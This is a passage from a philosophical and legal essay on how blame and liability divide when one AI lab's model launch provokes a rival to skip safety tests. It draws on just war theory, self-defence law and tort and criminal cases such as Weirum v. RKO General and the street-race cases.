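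On this view, an intervening agent can reduce the first agent's responsibility only by being a further cause that the first act needed to produce the harm, and some intervening agents don't reduce it at all. If a passenger breaks his leg jumping from a recklessly driven car because he fears for his life, we hold the driver fully responsible. The passenger had no reasonable alternative, so we treat his reaction as part of the circumstances in which the driver acted. Kaiserman says that the facts we hold fixed in this way tend to be "normal", which can mean that they are typical, that something is working as designed, or that some set of norms permits them.

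One of Kaiserman's trolley cases is closer to provocation than the bomb case. A wants V dead but cannot kill him directly, so she sends a runaway trolley towards ten people, knowing that B will save them by turning it onto a track where it will kill V. Like a provoker, A gives B a reason to act. Kaiserman holds that A is fully responsible for V's death, even though B is also responsible for it and may deserve praise.

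A rival that skips a safety test is harder to classify, because its behaviour can be normal in the sense of typical without being normal in the sense of permissible. Suppose companies in the industry usually cut their tests after a competitor's launch, although they shouldn't. If "normal" means typical, Lab B's reaction to Lab A's launch is part of the circumstances, and Lab A's responsibility is undiminished. If it means permissible, Lab B's decision is a separate cause, and Lab A merely contributed to the accident.

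The second choice awkwardly makes Lab A fully responsible if B had a good reason to cut its test but less responsible if B had a bad one, even if A had predicted the cut with equal confidence in both cases. The wrongness of B's decision would then reduce A's responsibility, which is close to what defenders of the pie believe. Kaiserman could reply that lightning has the same effect even though it involves no wrongdoing. But lightning striking a dead fuse is a freak event, while a reckless competitor may be entirely predictable. When the provoker could count on the responder's wrongdoing, it is more plausible to treat that wrongdoing as part of the circumstances, in which case the responder's blame makes no difference to how responsible the provoker is.

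The bomb cases are also a poor guide to a release because A's plan fails when the fuse goes out, and the passing enemy revives it for his own reasons. A launch that alarms Lab B produces the accident without first failing, and it does so by influencing B, as A could have expected.

By the same reasoning, the responder cannot use the provoker as an excuse. In the trolley case, B pulls the switch because ten people are in danger, and he acts as freely as he would if the trolley had broken loose by accident. It would be different if A had hypnotised him into pulling it, because he would not have been acting on a reason. Lab B's managers fear losing customers, which is a reason they can weigh against the danger of skipping a test. They might have a partial excuse if they panicked so badly that they hardly thought about it, but the excuse would come from the panic, not from Lab A's fault in causing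 it.

### Measuring a contribution

If causes can contribute more or less, it would help to know how much. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, holds that causation itself is all or nothing but that different causes can contribute to it to different extents, and he offers a probabilistic measure. Suppose that several causes, C₁ to Cₙ, together bring about an effect E. The contribution of any one of them, Cᵢ, is

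P(E | Cᵢ) ÷ [P(E | C₁) + … + P(E | Cₙ)]

where P(E | Cᵢ) is the probability of the effect given that cause. The formula compares how close each cause came to being enough by itself.

Kaiserman illustrates it with a company committee that votes unanimously not to replace old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the three other members have one each, so a motion needs three votes to pass. If each member is equally likely to vote either way, the motion has an 87.5% chance of passing once the chair votes in favour, because it fails only if all three others oppose it. It has a 62.5% chance once an ordinary member votes in favour, because it passes if either the chair or both of the remaining members agree. The chair and one ordinary member can pass the motion together, and between them the chair's contribution is 87.5 ÷ (87.5 + 62.5), or about 58%, and the ordinary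 member's is about 42%.

These contributions add up to 100% for one way of causing the injury, but the same injury can be caused in several ways at once, so they are not shares of a single pie. The chair's vote was enough with any one of the other three members' votes, and those three votes were enough without the chair's. In *Two Assassins* each bullet is a complete cause, so each contributes 100%. In *Hardy Victim* the two bullets contribute 50% each if they are equally dangerous.

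Other measures give different results. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed scoring an agent's responsibility as 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. In a 5–4 vote, the outcome already depends on each person in the majority, so each scores 1. In a 9–0 vote, four others would have to switch sides first, so each voter scores 1/5. On this measure, A is fully responsible in *Hardy Victim* but half responsible in *Two Assassins*, which is the reverse of Kaiserman's result.

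Kaiserman suspects that thinking of responsibility as a pie to be divided has influenced Chockler and Halpern's intuitions. They admit that responsibility also seems more spread out when a motion passes 100–99 than when it passes 1–0, although their measure gives every winning voter a score of 1 in both votes. Since the score is the same, the difference they sense may be a response to the number of people involved.

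Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* is more sceptical. It argues that if causal contributions came in degrees, there would be several equally plausible ways to measure them, and that the appearance of degrees is an illusion that can be explained. The conflict over the assassins gives this argument some support. Anyone who wants to assign a developer an exact percentage should first explain why one measure is right and the others are wrong.

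Kaiserman's formula has a further limitation when the first agent provokes the second. It suits causes that combine, such as two bullets, or published model weights and the criminal who misuses them. The criminal still needs the weights when he acts. But once Lab B has dropped its test, the chance of an accident is 5% whether or not Lab A launched. Kaiserman leaves an event out of a set of joint causes if the others would have been enough without it, so the launch doesn't seem to belong in the same set as the decision it provoked. It can belong to an earlier set, with facts such as B's readiness to panic, but that set gives us no way to divide blame between the two labs.

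### The responder's second wrong

Even if blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between the labs, Lab B may seem worse than Lab A. Bazargan-Forward explains how this could be true without Lab A being any better. He asks whether Lab B's position in the chain, as the responder, makes its own conduct worse.

In the bulldozer example, the worker who leaves his keys behind makes a theft more likely, but the vandal decides whether his carelessness contributes to one. Bazargan-Forward imagines the worker watching the vandal approach on a security camera, unable to stop her. If she takes the bulldozer, she makes him a contributor to a harm he didn't want and exposes him to claims for compensation. She therefore wrongs both the people whose property she damages and the worker.

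Bazargan-Forward defends a right that others not use what we have done for wrongful ends that we reject, when this would make us liable. He does not claim a general right that others do nothing to make us liable. He thinks the vandal violates the narrower right even if the worker never has to pay anything, because it is bad for the worker that others would be entitled to impose costs on him.

The right protects careless people too. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a man gets rid of his guns by throwing them out of his car window in a crime-ridden part of town, and a criminal uses one to commit murder. He maintains that the murderer wrongs the man as well as the victim, though the man would be hypocritical to complain.

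The second wrong, to the first agent, can increase the responder's liability. Suppose the only way to prevent a harm is to break the responder's wrist, but the harm is slightly too small to justify this. Breaking the wrist would also prevent the wrong to the first agent, which might be enough to make it proportionate. But it would not make the first agent's conduct any less careless. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether an intervening agent ever makes the first act less bad, so his argument can explain why the two agents differ without reducing the first agent's blame.

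The argument applies less clearly to provocation, which he does not separate from enabling here. The vandal uses the keys, and someone who builds a weapon with published model weights uses the weights. But a competitor alarmed by a launch does not use the launch for anything and would probably prefer it had never happened. If the second wrong depends on using the first agent's act, Lab B may not wrong Lab A by dropping its test, although it certainly wrongs anyone hurt in the accident.

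The provoker's act can also be more dangerous than the responder's. In an example that Bazargan-Forward credits to a referee, the first agent's act has a 95% chance of leading one person to do something that would have a 95% chance of causing harm. It has a 5% chance of instead leading a second person to do something that would have only a 5% chance of causing the same harm. The risk through the first person is 90.25%. Bazargan-Forward's article gives the risk through the second as 0.0025%, but 5% of 5% is 0.25%. The first agent therefore took a total risk of 90.5%, far more than the second person's 5%, even if the harm eventually comes through the second person. Similarly, if a developer's launch is likely to alarm a very reckless competitor, but a fairly careful one responds instead and has an accident, the developer cannot assume that it behaved better than the careful competitor.

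The responder may also have a complaint. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, argues that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, apart from any punishment. He imagines a teacher who has to seat one of two seven-year-olds, Billy and Bobby, next to a boy named Jack. Whoever sits there will become Jack's best friend, and at 20 Jack will persuade him to commit a serious assault. If Billy gets the seat, he is responsible for the assault because he commits it intentionally and without an excuse. But Tadros thinks the seat was bad luck for Billy, and that a teacher who could see the future should toss a coin to decide who sits there. He also imagines waking from a coma and learning that he had been involved in an assault. He would much rather have been the victim than the attacker, and he says most people he has asked agree, though he admits this is not a scientific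 survey.

If Tadros is right, someone who foreseeably leads others to do wrong harms them as well as their victims. Bazargan-Forward denies that the responder has a complaint matching the first agent's, because the first act does not by itself make the responder responsible for anything. Both claims could be true, since Billy's complaint would be that the teacher carelessly exposed him to a bad influence. Lab B's engineers might have a similar complaint about Lab A's launch if it led their managers to pressure them into approving an unsafe model. That would give Lab A another reason to consider Lab B's reaction, but it would not make the engineers any less responsible for what they approved.

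### Why blame and compensation add up differently

Tadros speaks of distributing responsibility, but he doesn't assume that there is a fixed amount of it, and he says that two people can be fully responsible for the same event. The teacher distributes the bad luck of becoming a wrongdoer. In one version, she can seat the boys together, and each then commits a less serious wrong. In another, she can seat both away from Jack, and neither does wrong.

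Compensation has a limit that blame lacks. If each of two assassins is fully responsible for a man's death, many people can fully blame both, but his family has lost his income only once. The total the killers owe for that loss cannot exceed it, so when one of them pays, the other owes the family less but is no less guilty.

The limit does not settle how much each should pay. Kaiserman considers two companies, Big Corp and Little Corp, that negligently keep using old equipment. A short circuit at each starts a small fire that would have burned out on its own, but the fires join and destroy Greta's house. Under traditional joint and several liability, Greta can sue either company for her whole loss, so she doesn't have to track down everyone at fault. Kaiserman argues that each company should instead be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the damage. Under his rule,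 Greta bears part of the loss if either company cannot pay.

He holds this because he sees the law of civil wrongs as a way of correcting what one party has done to another. On that view, Big Corp has no duty to cover what Little Corp can't pay. But Greta did nothing wrong, and it is hard to see why she should bear the cost of Little Corp's bankruptcy when Big Corp helped burn down her house. Under either rule, we can still blame both companies severely.

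Fairness between the wrongdoers is a separate matter from what they owe the victim. Tadros thinks fairness gives Billy some claim to extra resources, because he was unlucky to be seated next to Jack. But Billy also has a special connection to the injury he caused, which may give him a stronger duty than Bobby has to help the victim, even if this leaves Billy worse off. Similarly, Lab B could have a strong duty to compensate the people it hurt and still have a reasonable claim that Lab A should contribute.

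### A 100-million-dollar accident at Lab B

Suppose Lab A's release leads Lab B to drop its full safety tests, and B then has an accident that costs members of the public $100 million. Investigators establish that B would have run the full tests if not for A's release, and that the tests would have caught the fault.

Before the release, Lab A could have foreseen that releasing would add 1.6 percentage points to the chance of this accident, an expected loss of $1.6 million. Lab B added 4 points when it dropped its tests, an expected loss of $4 million. These figures add up to $5.6 million, more than the total expected loss of $3.8 million after the release. They can exceed the total because each measures the difference one decision makes, not a share of the total.

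Suppose the investigators discover that B's managers had an excuse, because a false report had convinced them that the tests were redundant. If the amount of blame for the accident were fixed, B's share would have to pass to someone else, and Lab A might become more to blame, although it had done nothing different and knew nothing more. If the investigators instead discovered that B's managers had laughed about the danger, Lab A would become less to blame. Neither result is believable unless Lab A could have known these facts when it decided to launch.

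Damages do have to be divided. Suppose a court holds both labs liable for 100 million dollars and sets Lab A's fair share at 40%, but Lab B has only 30 million left. Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover 30 million from B and the remaining 70 million from A. If each lab owes only its own share, A pays 40 million, B pays its 30 million, and the victims go without the other 30 million. If B had paid the full 100 million, the victims could have recovered nothing more from A, but they would have had just as much reason to blame A.

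Lab A would therefore be wrong to decide whether to launch based on its expected share of the losses. Suppose that, apart from the risk of an accident at Lab B, launching now rather than later is worth 1 million dollars in total to everyone affected. If Lab A counts only its 40% share of the added 1.6 million in expected losses, the risk appears to cost 640,000 dollars and the launch seems worthwhile. But the full 1.6 million is more than the launch is worth, whoever pays for the losses.

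## When it is wrong to provoke others: arguments from war and self-defence

Lab A has to decide whether to launch before anyone knows what Lab B will do. It can foresee that B might cause an accident. If A gives that harm less weight because B would be the one to cause it, A is applying a discount. Philosophers have debated such discounts most closely in the ethics of war, where an attack by one side often leads the other to kill civilians.

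Under just war theory, the traditional theory of when and how states may fight, a war with a just cause can still be wrong if its harm is out of proportion to its good. The philosopher Thomas Hurka gives an example in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005). The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO, the Western military alliance, a just cause for war, but most people think that defending the country by force would have been terribly wrong because it risked a global nuclear war. The nuclear war would have grown out of a Soviet response to NATO, so whether it counts against NATO's decision depends on how to treat harm that an opponent does in reply.

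*Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism* (Bazargan, now Bazargan-Forward, 2012) discusses two wars that raised this problem. In 1999, as NATO planned to bomb Serbia over Kosovo, its commander, General Wesley Clark, told the US secretary of state that Serb forces would "almost certainly" attack civilians in response and that NATO could not prevent it. NATO went ahead, and the bombing triggered the worst of the atrocities that followed. The US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 set off an insurgency whose members deliberately killed thousands of Iraqi civilians, partly to threaten people they saw as collaborators. Bazargan calls such harms "enabled", though the two wars mostly provoked them.

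### Three weights for provoked harm

A government that foresees such killings could leave them out of its calculation, give them the same weight as unintended deaths from its own bombs, or give them less weight.

Ignoring provoked deaths altogether is the hardest position to defend. Bazargan points out that it would let a state provoke millions of deaths in pursuit of any just aim, however minor. It also gives absurd results when a state must choose the least harmful way to reach its goal. Suppose a state can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by doing something that will lead others to kill a million. If the million deaths don't count, the state must choose the second option. McMahan makes the same point in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War* (2011) with the example of a man who can keep his wallet only by provoking a mugger into a reaction that kills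 bystanders. If provoked deaths don't count, the bystanders' deaths are no objection to his keeping it.

Hurka adds that an enemy always acts wrongly by resisting a just war. If wrongful responses did not count, the proportionality condition would exclude all the harm of that resistance and forbid almost nothing. He also thinks that a war's good effects count even when they depend on other people's later decisions. Ending all war would count in a war's favour, even though other states would still have to decide not to fight. By the same reasoning, a developer that counts the safety research its launch may inspire in rivals should also count the tests it may lead them to drop.

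McMahan leans towards giving provoked deaths full weight, reduced only for uncertainty about whether the other side will respond. He imagines two equally effective ways to achieve a just aim. One kills some innocent people as a side effect. The other kills nobody directly but is certain to provoke the enemy into a response that kills more. McMahan thinks we should choose the option that kills the fewest people, but discounting provoked deaths could favour the deadlier one. To use invented numbers, if provoked deaths count half, nineteen of them weigh less than ten deaths we cause directly.

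This is a good argument, but McMahan accepts in the same article that how a harm comes about can matter. Suppose that ten enemy fighters are also medics, each due to perform an operation that would save a civilian's life and that nobody else can do. Killing the fighters might be proportionate even though the ten civilians will then die, and even if killing ten bystanders in the same attack would be disproportionate. But preventing a rescue differs from provoking a killing, so anyone who thinks provoked harms should count for less needs a separate reason.

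Bazargan objects that under full weight, nearly every war with a just cause might be wrong, including the war against Nazi Germany. The philosopher David Rodin pointed out that defeating Germany might have caused more harm than it averted. The Allies' war might fail the test if they had to count all the harm the Germans did while fighting back, on the ground that the Allies could have avoided it by giving in. Bazargan admits that this objection is not decisive, since some pacifists would welcome the result. The objection also relies on a very uncertain estimate of the consequences of a German victory.

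Counting provoked harms in full also seems to give power to the worst people. McMahan imagines someone who can kill millions by pressing a button and is ready to do so whenever anyone opposes him. If those deaths count in full, it may be wrong to resist him. McMahan replies that a partial discount would not solve this problem, because the blackmailer could threaten more people. He adds that defying a blackmailer may deter others, and that this benefit should be weighed against the deaths. In any case, an ordinary launch involves no blackmail. Lab B drops its test because it fears losing customers. It does not threaten to drop the test to keep Lab A's model off the market, so Lab A would not be rewarding a threat by taking Lab B's response into account.

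Hurka considers a range of possible discounts and leaves the question unresolved, though Bazargan calls the discount the common-sense view and lists Hurka among its defenders. One possibility is to discount a harm only if the victim brings it on himself, as a suicide bomber does, or if the later choice merely affects how much harm the first act causes. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, bombing damaged Iraq's water filtration plants, and some civilians died later because their government was slow to repair them, so the delay made the bombing deadlier. A Soviet nuclear attack in 1968 would have been a new harmful process, so NATO could not have discounted it under this rule.

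The same rule would distinguish between reactions to an AI release. If criminals use a new model to attack computer systems that a government has neglected to patch, the neglect increases the harm the model does, and the developer might argue that the harm should count less against it. If a rival rushes out its own untested model and causes an accident, the harm comes from a new process, and the developer could not make that argument.

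In a later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka gives a reason on each side. We should apparently take the world as we find it, because the fact that an act will kill civilians matters far more than exactly why it will. But people should not gain protection from their own bad character, as they would if their readiness to do terrible things made it wrong to fight them. He judges that the Iraq War did too little good to justify the havoc it caused, but does not say how much of that havoc he would discount.

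One of Hurka's examples involves an arms race. A country under attack from the east may know that defending itself successfully will show its western neighbour how useful an army can be. The neighbour then builds up its forces, the next country along does the same, and those two eventually go to war. Hurka thinks nobody would condemn the first country for defending itself, but he finds the objection much more persuasive against an outside power that chooses to intervene.

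A developer choosing a launch date usually resembles the outside power more than the country under attack. The most persuasive reasons for holding someone less responsible for the responses they provoke come from cases of resisting a wrong, and most launches do not resist one. A lab that wants to use these reasons would have to show that it is defending people against a dangerous rival and that launching helps to protect them.

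### When a duty to protect removes the discount

Bazargan is sympathetic to a discount but denies that any fixed weight can be right for every case. He thinks the discount disappears when an agent has a special duty to protect the people who get hurt.

Bazargan's main example is a police force that cannot catch a serial killer but has caught his former associate, who has murdered far fewer people and hates him. If the police arm her and let her go, she will very probably find and kill him, but they will have freed another serial killer. Bazargan thinks no police force may do this, even if it saves lives. The job of the police is to prevent murders, so they do the opposite of their job when they knowingly help one to happen. They must therefore give her future murders at least as much weight as deaths that they cause themselves as a side effect.

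An occupying army has a similar duty because it governs the territory, whether or not it has any right to be there. On this view, the coalition in Iraq could not discount the insurgents' killings. It was less responsible than the insurgents, who killed on purpose, but it could not excuse itself by saying it did everything it could to protect civilians, because it had put itself in a position where it would foreseeably fail to protect them.

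Bazargan would let a state that only bombs from the air apply the discount, because it does not govern anyone on the ground. His view therefore seems to let NATO, which fought over Kosovo from the air, discount the attacks that Clark predicted. That is hard to accept when the warning was so clear and the victims included people NATO meant to help. One possible answer is that a state takes on a duty to protect people when it intervenes for their sake, which would make Kosovo more like Iraq.

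Bazargan mentions four possible grounds for such a duty: a public mandate, political control, friendship and an explicit promise. A private AI developer normally has no mandate to protect the public and does not govern it, and most of the people whom a rival's model may injure have no relationship with the company. A promise is therefore the most likely source of a duty to them. But a promise to test its own models does not commit a lab to preventing accidents with other developers' models, and a general statement about benefiting humanity probably doesn't either. The lab would have to promise something wider, such as slowing down if its launches led rivals to abandon their tests. A government-owned lab is different, because a state has a duty to protect its citizens.

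Most developers therefore lack the kind of duty that would remove a discount, but it does not follow that they are entitled to one. Neither Bazargan nor Hurka says how large the discount would be.

### The bully and the provocateur

The law of self-defence suggests another approach, which is to ask when people are entitled to risk provoking someone. In *Provocateurs*, Ferzan (2013) tries to explain why a person who intentionally provokes a deadly fight may not defend himself with deadly force. In one example, a white supremacist shouts racial abuse at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader. Mourners rush at him, and he shoots several of them dead. The mourners were wrong to attack him, since insults do not justify violence, but it seems equally clear that he had no right to shoot.

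An attacker makes it permissible to use force against him. The man at the funeral does not make this permissible, so Ferzan needs another explanation of how he loses his right to self-defence. She argues that he loses it by starting the fight. Provocateurs lose the right when they knowingly risk a violent response without justification or excuse, but only against the degree of force they expected. Someone who should have foreseen an attack but failed to still has the right, so her test is harder to meet than ordinary foreseeability.

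Much depends on what counts as a justification. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman for leaving her house, Ferzan thinks that she, like Kaplan's student, may still go out, even if she knows she might have to defend herself. Otherwise violent people could decide where everyone else was allowed to go. In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character also exercises an ordinary freedom when he goes out looking like an easy victim, but he does it so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. Ferzan thinks he has no justification, because he is a vigilante who takes over the role of the state.

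Her rule limits what provocateurs themselves may do or complain about. Lab A would be in a poor position to complain if it recklessly alarmed Lab B and then lost customers to B's rushed product. People injured by that product would keep all their grounds for complaint, because they provoked nobody.

Provocateurs acquire a duty to intervene when the person they put in danger is someone else. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Ferzan thinks Iago would have had to stop the murder if he could, even if doing so harmed him. Iago might therefore have had to use force against Othello, although the man at the funeral may not use deadly force against the people he provoked.

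A developer therefore has a stronger duty to act than a bystander does when both learn that the developer's launch has led a rival to drop a test. The developer might warn the rival, offer help with the test or tell a regulator. The duty may be weaker if the launch was reasonable, unlike Iago's lies. Still, someone who lights a fire for a good reason has more responsibility than a passer-by to put it out when it spreads.

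### Whether other people's wrongs are your business

The woman who defies the bully mainly endangers herself, whereas a launch endangers other people. The legal philosopher Antony Duff disagrees with Moore about how much this difference matters. Duff also defends the separate category for accomplices that Moore rejects.

As Ferzan describes the dispute, Duff sees a difference in kind between intending another person's wrong and merely foreseeing it, because a foreseen wrong may not be one's business. A doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl under the age of consent may know that this makes illegal sex more likely, but Duff thinks the doctor can reasonably say that she need only consider what is medically right for her patient. If she prescribed them to encourage the sex, she would make it her business.

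Moore replies that the freedom to risk one's own safety does not extend to risking other people's. A man may be free to cross Central Park alone at night, but he is not similarly free to send someone else across it to buy him cigarettes. He also may not stack another person's flax beside a railway if he knows the engines throw out sparks.

Heidi Hurd posed the general problem in the title of a 2001 article on American tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs: *Is It Wrong to Do Right When Others Do Wrong?* One answer comes from the law of road accidents. Ferzan notes that if a careless driver crosses into oncoming traffic, another driver who can avoid her must do so, even though he has the right of way. But swerving is a small burden for him, whereas a doctor who refused treatment because of what others might do could seriously harm her patient.

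Ferzan accepts part of each position. People who act to bring about a crime are usually culpable, but people without that purpose are not always entitled to ignore what they foresee. Even if Iago had wanted only to torment Othello, he should answer for Desdemona's death if he knew Othello might kill her. Ferzan does not give a complete account of when people may disregard others' wrongs in deciding what to do.

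The doctor owes her patient treatment, and she can hardly provide it without accepting the risk. A company rarely owes its customers a launch on a particular day, and it can often take account of a rival without giving up much, as the careful driver does. A developer therefore has a weaker case than the doctor if it says that its job is to serve customers and that Lab B is responsible for its own testing.

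### What Lab A should weigh

The first consideration is why a lab launches. If Lab A wants to panic Lab B into an accident, it is in much the same position as Blomberg's informer, who tells the truth to get a man killed. The launch is then unjustified, even if harm that comes about through B's choices counts for less. If Lab A only foresees that B may cut its tests, it should consider how likely that is and how much harm would follow beyond what would have happened anyway. McMahan makes this point about Afghanistan. The Taliban would have gone on killing civilians if US forces had left without ending the war, so what mattered was how many more they would kill if those forces stayed.

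Whether the response is reasonable also matters, although a reckless response can be just as easy to foresee. Lab A has most reason to go ahead with its launch when Lab B, like the bully, tries to control it with threats. If B responds reasonably, for example by moving staff from an old project to a new one, A cannot blame the resulting harm on B's bad character, but it can still argue that the launch's benefits outweigh that harm.

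Only some benefits can help to justify a harm. Hurka argues that the Second World War's role in ending the Depression could not help to justify the killing, because merely economic gains are the wrong kind of reason for killing. By analogy, a lab's profits may be a poor reason to risk lives, while better medical care is a good one. The analogy is imperfect, because a launch is not an act of war, and people accept small risks of death for convenience when they drive.

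Lab A also has to consider whether it could achieve the same good with less provocation. The equivalent in war is the necessity condition, which forbids a harmful act if an alternative has a better balance of benefits and harms. Lab A should not defend its plan by comparing it with something worse it might otherwise do. Hurka excludes wrongful alternatives from the comparison, because a state cannot justify one bad war by saying it would otherwise have fought a worse one.

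Suppose Lab A does not want Lab B to cut its tests but foresees that it may. Lab A's launch adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of an accident at B, and discounting that by half gives 0.8. In the earlier example, a 50% chance that B would not react also gave 0.8, but there the uncertainty lowered the expected number of accidents. A discount leaves that number unchanged and gives each accident less weight. If Lab A applied both, it would count only 0.4 points.

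As before, an accident would cost $100 million, and the planned launch is worth $1 million apart from that risk. Suppose Lab A could instead choose a less alarming launch worth $900,000. This launch would raise Lab B's chance of cutting its tests from 30% to only 45%, which would add 0.6 percentage points to the chance of an accident. The table shows the net value of each launch.

| Weight given to provoked harm | Planned launch | Less alarming launch |
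|---|---|---|
| None | +$1.0 million | +$0.9 million |
| Half | +$0.2 million | +$0.6 million |
| Full | −$0.6 million | +$0.3 million |

If Lab A had no alternative to its planned launch, the launch would have a positive net value only if the discount were more than 37.5%, and nobody has explained how to choose between 30% and 40%. If Lab A had promised to prevent this kind of accident, then under Bazargan's argument the harm would count in full, and the launch would have a negative net value. The table is also lenient towards the launch, because it gives a dollar of harm the same weight as a dollar of benefit, whereas just war theorists usually give harm more weight.

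How much Lab A discounts provoked harm matters much less when it has a less alarming way to launch. The less alarming launch is better unless provoked harm counts for less than a tenth of its full weight, so Lab A can usually make this choice without settling the philosophical dispute.

Suppose Lab A goes ahead with its original plan and then learns that B has dropped its test. B could still save an expected $4 million by testing properly. If the launch never leads B to keep a test it would otherwise have dropped, there is a four-in-seven chance that B would have kept this test without the launch. If Lab A could persuade B to run the test by lending B its testing tools, at a cost to Lab A of $200,000, Lab A would have very little excuse for refusing.

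## How courts and experimental subjects assign blame for provoked harm

Philosophers who discount provoked harm have to decide how much weight to give it, while judges usually decide only whether a defendant is liable for what another person did in response. American and English courts have reached very different results in cases about a radio contest, street races, a religious march and a fatal dose of heroin. The result depends a lot on whether the case is civil, where a victim wants compensation, or criminal, where the state seeks punishment.

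### The radio station that started a race

In July 1970 KHJ, a Los Angeles station with 48% of the local teenage audience, sent a disc jockey known as "The Real Don Steele" around the city in a red car. The station broadcast where he was heading, and the first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, each reached one stop too late and followed Steele toward the next. They jostled for position behind him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another motorist's car onto the center divider, where it overturned and killed him. Sentner paused to tell a police officer about the accident, then drove on, found Steele and collected a prize.

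The dead man's wife and children sued. Sentner settled for the limits of his insurance policy, and the jury returned a $300,000 verdict against Baime and the station. A unanimous California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (Mosk, 1975).

The station argued that it was entitled to assume other people would drive carefully. Mosk replied that nobody can rely on this assumption when they should anticipate carelessness. Reckless driving by excited teenagers was what made the contest dangerous, so it could not excuse the station. Steele had testified that he noticed cars following him from stop to stop. Mosk thought it irrelevant that the contest had injured nobody before, since otherwise the first victim of a dangerous scheme could never win compensation.

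Foreseeability alone was not enough, because almost every act carries some conceivable danger. Mosk also weighed the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the usefulness of the contest, and concluded that neither entertainment nor advertising revenue could justify the risk of a high-speed chase. He added that the station could have attracted listeners with a safer contest. A judge who took the same approach to Lab A would ask why it had rejected the less alarming launch.

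In *Weirum*, the radio station KHJ warned that the decision would make a department store liable whenever customers hurt themselves rushing to a "while-they-last" sale. Justice Mosk thought the sale was different because the customers' haste is an incidental result of scarcity, whereas the station had set up a pursuit on public streets that only one driver could win, and its announcers had kept urging the drivers on. Most AI launches look more like the sale, because the developer wants customers and its rivals' haste is usually a side effect. *Weirum* would be a much better precedent against a developer that offered its rivals a prize for launching first.

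The station also relied on the rule that people generally have no duty to control what others do. Mosk held that this rule protects people who fail to help, whereas the station had made the dead man's position worse by its own act. He cited a 1925 Utah case in which employees on a company's parade float threw candy to the crowd, and children running to collect it injured a spectator. A release is also an act, so a developer could not defend itself by saying it had merely failed to restrain its competitors.

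### The risks that made the act careless

American judges often take general rules from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or makes that misconduct possible. Under section 34, when another person's independent act is also a cause of the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful.

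Suppose Lab A launches a model that it should have known would leak its users' personal data, and the launch also alarms Lab B into dropping its tests. The launch was careless because of the leak, so under section 34 Lab A would owe nothing for an accident at Lab B, even if the launch helped to cause it. But suppose instead that the launch was careless because Lab B had already told Lab A that it would skip its tests if it fell behind. The risk of an accident at Lab B would then be what made the launch careless, and Lab B's free choice would give Lab A no defence.

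Mosk stated much the same principle in *Weirum*. He took it from *Richardson v. Ham*, a 1955 California case in which young men started an unattended bulldozer, much as the vandal does in Bazargan-Forward's example. In civil law, the principle largely displaces Hart and Honoré's view that a later voluntary act breaks the chain of causation, but it helps a plaintiff only if they can first show that launching the model was careless. That is difficult, because a court could easily decide that a company may compete with its rivals without first checking how well they will cope.

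### Two street races

Rival labs are more like two drivers who goad each other than like a radio station and its listeners. In Pennsylvania, a man named Root accepted a challenge from another driver, Hall, to race at night on a rural highway. They drove between 70 and 90 miles an hour where the limit was 50. Near a bridge, where the road narrowed to two lanes, Hall pulled out to pass and hit an oncoming truck head-on. Hall died, and a jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter.

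In *Commonwealth v. Root* (Jones, 1961), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed Root's manslaughter conviction. Chief Justice Jones accepted that Root had driven recklessly and unlawfully, but held that manslaughter also requires a direct cause of death. Civil courts use the looser test of "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to justify liability, and Jones said they had stretched it to help injured people recover damages. They had held a man liable for selling a cartridge to a boy under 16 who later fired it and injured someone. They had also held an employer liable when a passing car hit a girl walking around its driver's double-parked truck. Jones argued that if prosecutors could use the same test, a driver could be guilty of manslaughter for double parking.

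Jones contrasted Root with a racer named Levin, who had swerved in front of another car and forced it into a tree, whereas Root had not forced Hall to do anything. Jones also thought that Root would escape liability even under the civil test, because Hall knew the danger and recklessly chose to pass.

Justice Eagen dissented, and his account of the facts was stronger than the majority's. Nobody had proved that Hall saw the truck before he pulled out. Root had also slowed to 90 while Hall was beside him, which probably stopped Hall from dropping back into the right-hand lane. Eagen considered an attempt to pass a normal response to a race that Root had helped to create. He also pointed out that if the truck driver had died, the majority's reasoning would have cleared Root of responsibility for that death too, although the truck driver had never agreed to race anybody.

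In April 1980, Michael McFadden and Matthew Sulgrove were racing along a city street in Des Moines, Iowa, and McFadden kept moving across to stop Sulgrove from passing. Sulgrove lost control at about 80 miles an hour, crossed the median and hit an oncoming car, killing himself and Faith Ellis, a six-year-old passenger in that car. McFadden's car touched neither of the others. In *State v. McFadden* (Allbee, 1982), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld McFadden's convictions for both deaths.

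Allbee saw no reason to require a more direct cause in this kind of criminal case than in a civil one. He thought the existing requirements, that the prosecutor prove recklessness and that the death be foreseeable, would prevent harsh results. He also rejected what he took to be Jones's view, that street racing is not generally likely to kill anyone. Sulgrove had chosen to race, but that did not clear McFadden of responsibility for Sulgrove's death. Other courts disagree. Allbee cited a 1974 Oregon decision that refused to apply the state's manslaughter law where the victim had knowingly and voluntarily joined in the reckless conduct.

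Faith Ellis's death is the closer comparison for AI. If Lab B's haste ruins only Lab B, its managers helped bring that on themselves, but people injured by its model are in Ellis's position.

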